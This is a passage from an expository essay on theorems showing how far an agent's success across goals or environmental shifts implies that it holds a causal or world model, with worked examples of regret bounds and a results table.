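The effect in the example is 0.5, which the observer is sure to detect if the regret is no more than about 0.14. If the effect were 0.1 instead and the maximum regret were 0.04, a doctor who assumed no effect would exceed that limit under some mixture, but the observer's procedure might still miss the arrow.

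### When the agent's decision changes the environment

Richens and Everitt exclude decisions that influence the utility through the environment, such as controlling a sprinkler, which changes how wet the grass is. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a procedure for recovering the causal model in these cases.

In their simplest example, the decision affects a binary variable B, which may affect another binary variable A. The agent receives a utility of 1 if its decision equals A and 0 otherwise. The observer first fixes B at 0, which cuts the decision's influence on A, so the earlier method works again. The agent then chooses 0. If the observer mixes this intervention with one that sets A to 1, the agent switches to 1 when the weight on fixing B falls to 5/7, which gives P(A=0 | B=0) = 0.7. Fixing B at 1 instead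 gives P(A=0 | B=1) = 0.1, so B affects A.

The procedure does not recover how the decision affects B. Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the observer already knows the decision's direct effects, their other causes and their probabilities. In this example, the agent's behaviour could not supply that knowledge. Let b₀ be the probability that B is 0 after decision 0, and b₁ the probability that B is 0 after decision 1. Without any intervention, the advantage of decision 0 is

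0.6 · (b₀ + b₁) − 0.8

Under every other local intervention on A and B, the advantage also depends on b₀ and b₁ only through their sum, if at all. An agent with b₀ = 0.9 and b₁ = 0.3 therefore behaves exactly like one with b₀ = b₁ = 0.6, although the decision strongly affects B in the first case and doesn't affect it in the second. An agent can thus be optimal under all these shifts without knowing whether its decision affects B.

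The observer has to know all the arrows among the decision's causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects, which can be most of what there is to learn. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's sprinkler example, the agent controls the sprinkler and knows the month. The month affects rain, and both rain and the sprinkler affect the grass. The observer therefore has to know the whole graph in advance, and only the probabilities of the months and of rain remain to be found. The procedure also requires an agent with no regret. In the workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan describe the extension to agents that make mistakes as work in progress.

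Ceriscioli and Mohan also identify conditions under which one robust agent reveals the full causal model of an environment it shares with other agents. An observer can then calculate the other agents' best policies. For a sequence of decisions, the method analyses two consecutive time steps and replaces the earlier decision with a fixed rule. The result applies to all other steps if the transition probabilities never change. They do change in the farm example, where two days from the rainy season would suggest that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture, although it does have an effect in the dry season.

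### Many goals in a single environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes the current state and chooses an action. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must have at least two actions.

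A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out the steps of a repair or find an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable.

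The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose an action leads from state s to state s′ with probability 0.8. The agent must try this action 100 times, and its first move commits it to betting on either "at most k successes" or "more than k successes". An optimal agent bets on "more than k" for every k up to 79 and on "at most k" from 80 onwards. An observer who poses this bet for every k can infer that the probability is about 0.8.

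Mistakes move the switching point only slightly. With a failure rate of 50 percent, the agent may choose the worse bet only if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. With 100 attempts, the worse bet can meet this condition only when k is between 78 and 81. The observer's estimate therefore stays between about 0.78 and 0.82, even if the agent does only half as well as an optimal one.

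For a transition with probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.8 and goals of depth 101, the bound is 0.06 for an optimal agent and 0.18 for one with a failure rate of 90 percent. At a depth of 10,001, the bound for the second agent falls to 0.02. But the agent may know little about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, an optimal agent at depth 101 could be off by 0.004, four times the probability.

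The proof requires success on only about n bets for each transition, not on every possible goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) uses even simpler bets, such as r successes in a row against s failures in a row. When P = 0.8, an optimal agent prefers seven successes in a row to one failure, but prefers one failure to eight successes in a row. These bets reduce the error from order 1/√n to order (log n)/n.

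Such bets are close to asking the agent directly for the probabilities, so the theorem doesn't establish that success on more ordinary tasks would require the same knowledge. Experiments from 2026 by fellows of MATS, an AI safety research programme, suggest that it sometimes does. Agents trained on a handful of reward functions encoded accurate dynamics in several standard control tasks, even when the theory's assumptions failed. In a task with a simulated robot arm, the researchers recovered a model of the dynamics from an agent and trained new policies entirely on that model. The new policies were nearly optimal for goals about velocity, although the original agent had trained only on goals about position.

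### Why one step is not enough

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state does not need to know the transition probabilities. Such an agent can be optimal for all these goals even though its policy is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for each individual probability.

If an agent makes only one decision, its choice can show which action is more likely to reach a given state, but not how likely either is. It would choose the same action if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 as if they were 0.2 and 0.1. Goals with several steps provide a scale because they compare an action's results with a number k. The doctor in the disease example also makes only one decision, but there the mixtures with known advantages provide the scale.

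### Success on average

Bounding the failure rate on every goal is a strong requirement, because the bound is useless if the agent always fails on even one goal. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, varying the records' length. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested.

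The recovered transition probabilities were still accurate on average. Agents with longer training records could handle deeper goals with an average regret of at most 4 percent. The average error in the recovered probabilities shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth the agents could handle within that limit. The theorem gives the same rate, although it does not apply to these agents.

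Nayebi proves a result of this kind that also covers agents that choose their actions partly at random. It requires low regret only on average, with equal weight on bets across all transitions and all values of k. The proof uses the amount of success that a wrong bet loses. If the two outcomes have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, choosing the less likely one loses two thirds of the achievable success. An agent with an average regret of 2 percent on such bets can therefore choose wrongly at most 3 percent of the time. Bets with nearly equal chances reveal less, because a wrong choice loses little.

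Apart from a small term of order 1/n, one version of Nayebi's bound on the average error is

1.73/√n + 1.5 · (average regret)

With 10,000 attempts per bet and an average regret of 1 percent, this is about 0.03. Other constants are possible, but the bound never falls below the average regret, however many attempts the bets involve. By contrast, the error in the worst-case theorem goes to zero as depth increases, for any fixed failure rate below 100 percent.

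The difference matters because an agent can have low average regret without knowing anything about its environment. In an environment with 20 states, the average transition probability is 0.05, because the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1. An agent that always bets on "at most k", whatever the transition, would have an average regret of only about 5 percent when the number of attempts is large. An average regret of 5 percent therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned anything about this environment, and the regret needed to rule out such ignorance falls as the number of states grows.

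### One goal, or a state the agent cannot see

Success on a single task implies much less causal structure. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, consider an environment with n states and m actions whose transition probabilities are initially unknown, with a uniform prior over all possibilities. They prove that learning an optimal policy for any one non-constant reward function provides exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. This is the logarithm of m^n, the number of ways to assign one action to each state.

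For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. Forty-six bits could specify four or five of them to three decimal places. But the policy does not have to contain any particular probability, and someone who already knew something about the environment could learn less from it.

If the agent can't observe the full state, even success on many goals may not determine the underlying transition probabilities, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. Nayebi proves that low average regret still requires the agent's memory to distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions on the tests it faces. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that the environment can restart, so an observer can recreate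 the same history and test the agent repeatedly. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. Neither result recovers the hidden causal variables.

### Knowing what actions do is not knowing the whole graph

The table compares what the main results assume and what follows.

| Result | Where the agent must succeed | Required success | What its policy determines |
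|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | all mixtures of local interventions | low regret under each | approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility |
| Ceriscioli and Mohan | the same shifts, with decisions that change the environment | no regret | causal model, if the decision's direct effects are already known |
| Richens and colleagues | many goals in one environment | limited failure rate on each goal | approximate transition probabilities |
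| Nayebi | many bets in one fully observed environment | low average regret | transition probabilities that are accurate on average |
| Harwood and colleagues | one reward function in one environment | no regret | n log m bits about the transition probabilities |

Transition probabilities describe how the next state depends on the current state and action, but they generally don't show how variables within the same state affect one another. Suppose the state records whether a patient has X and Y, and the next state always follows the percentages from the undisturbed population, whatever the action. The model in which X causes Y and the one in which Y causes X then give the same transition probabilities. An agent could use either model to plan for any goal, so it could succeed on every goal without knowing the direction of the arrow.

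Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. How much more depends on what the agent can do. If one of its actions prevented X before Y could develop, the transition probabilities for that action would show whether Y responds, and the agent would need this information to achieve some of its goals. Nayebi's result also depends on the agent's actions, since the recovered probabilities describe causal effects only to the extent that choosing an action amounts to an intervention. Varied goals can therefore replace varied environments only for interventions that the agent can carry out itself.
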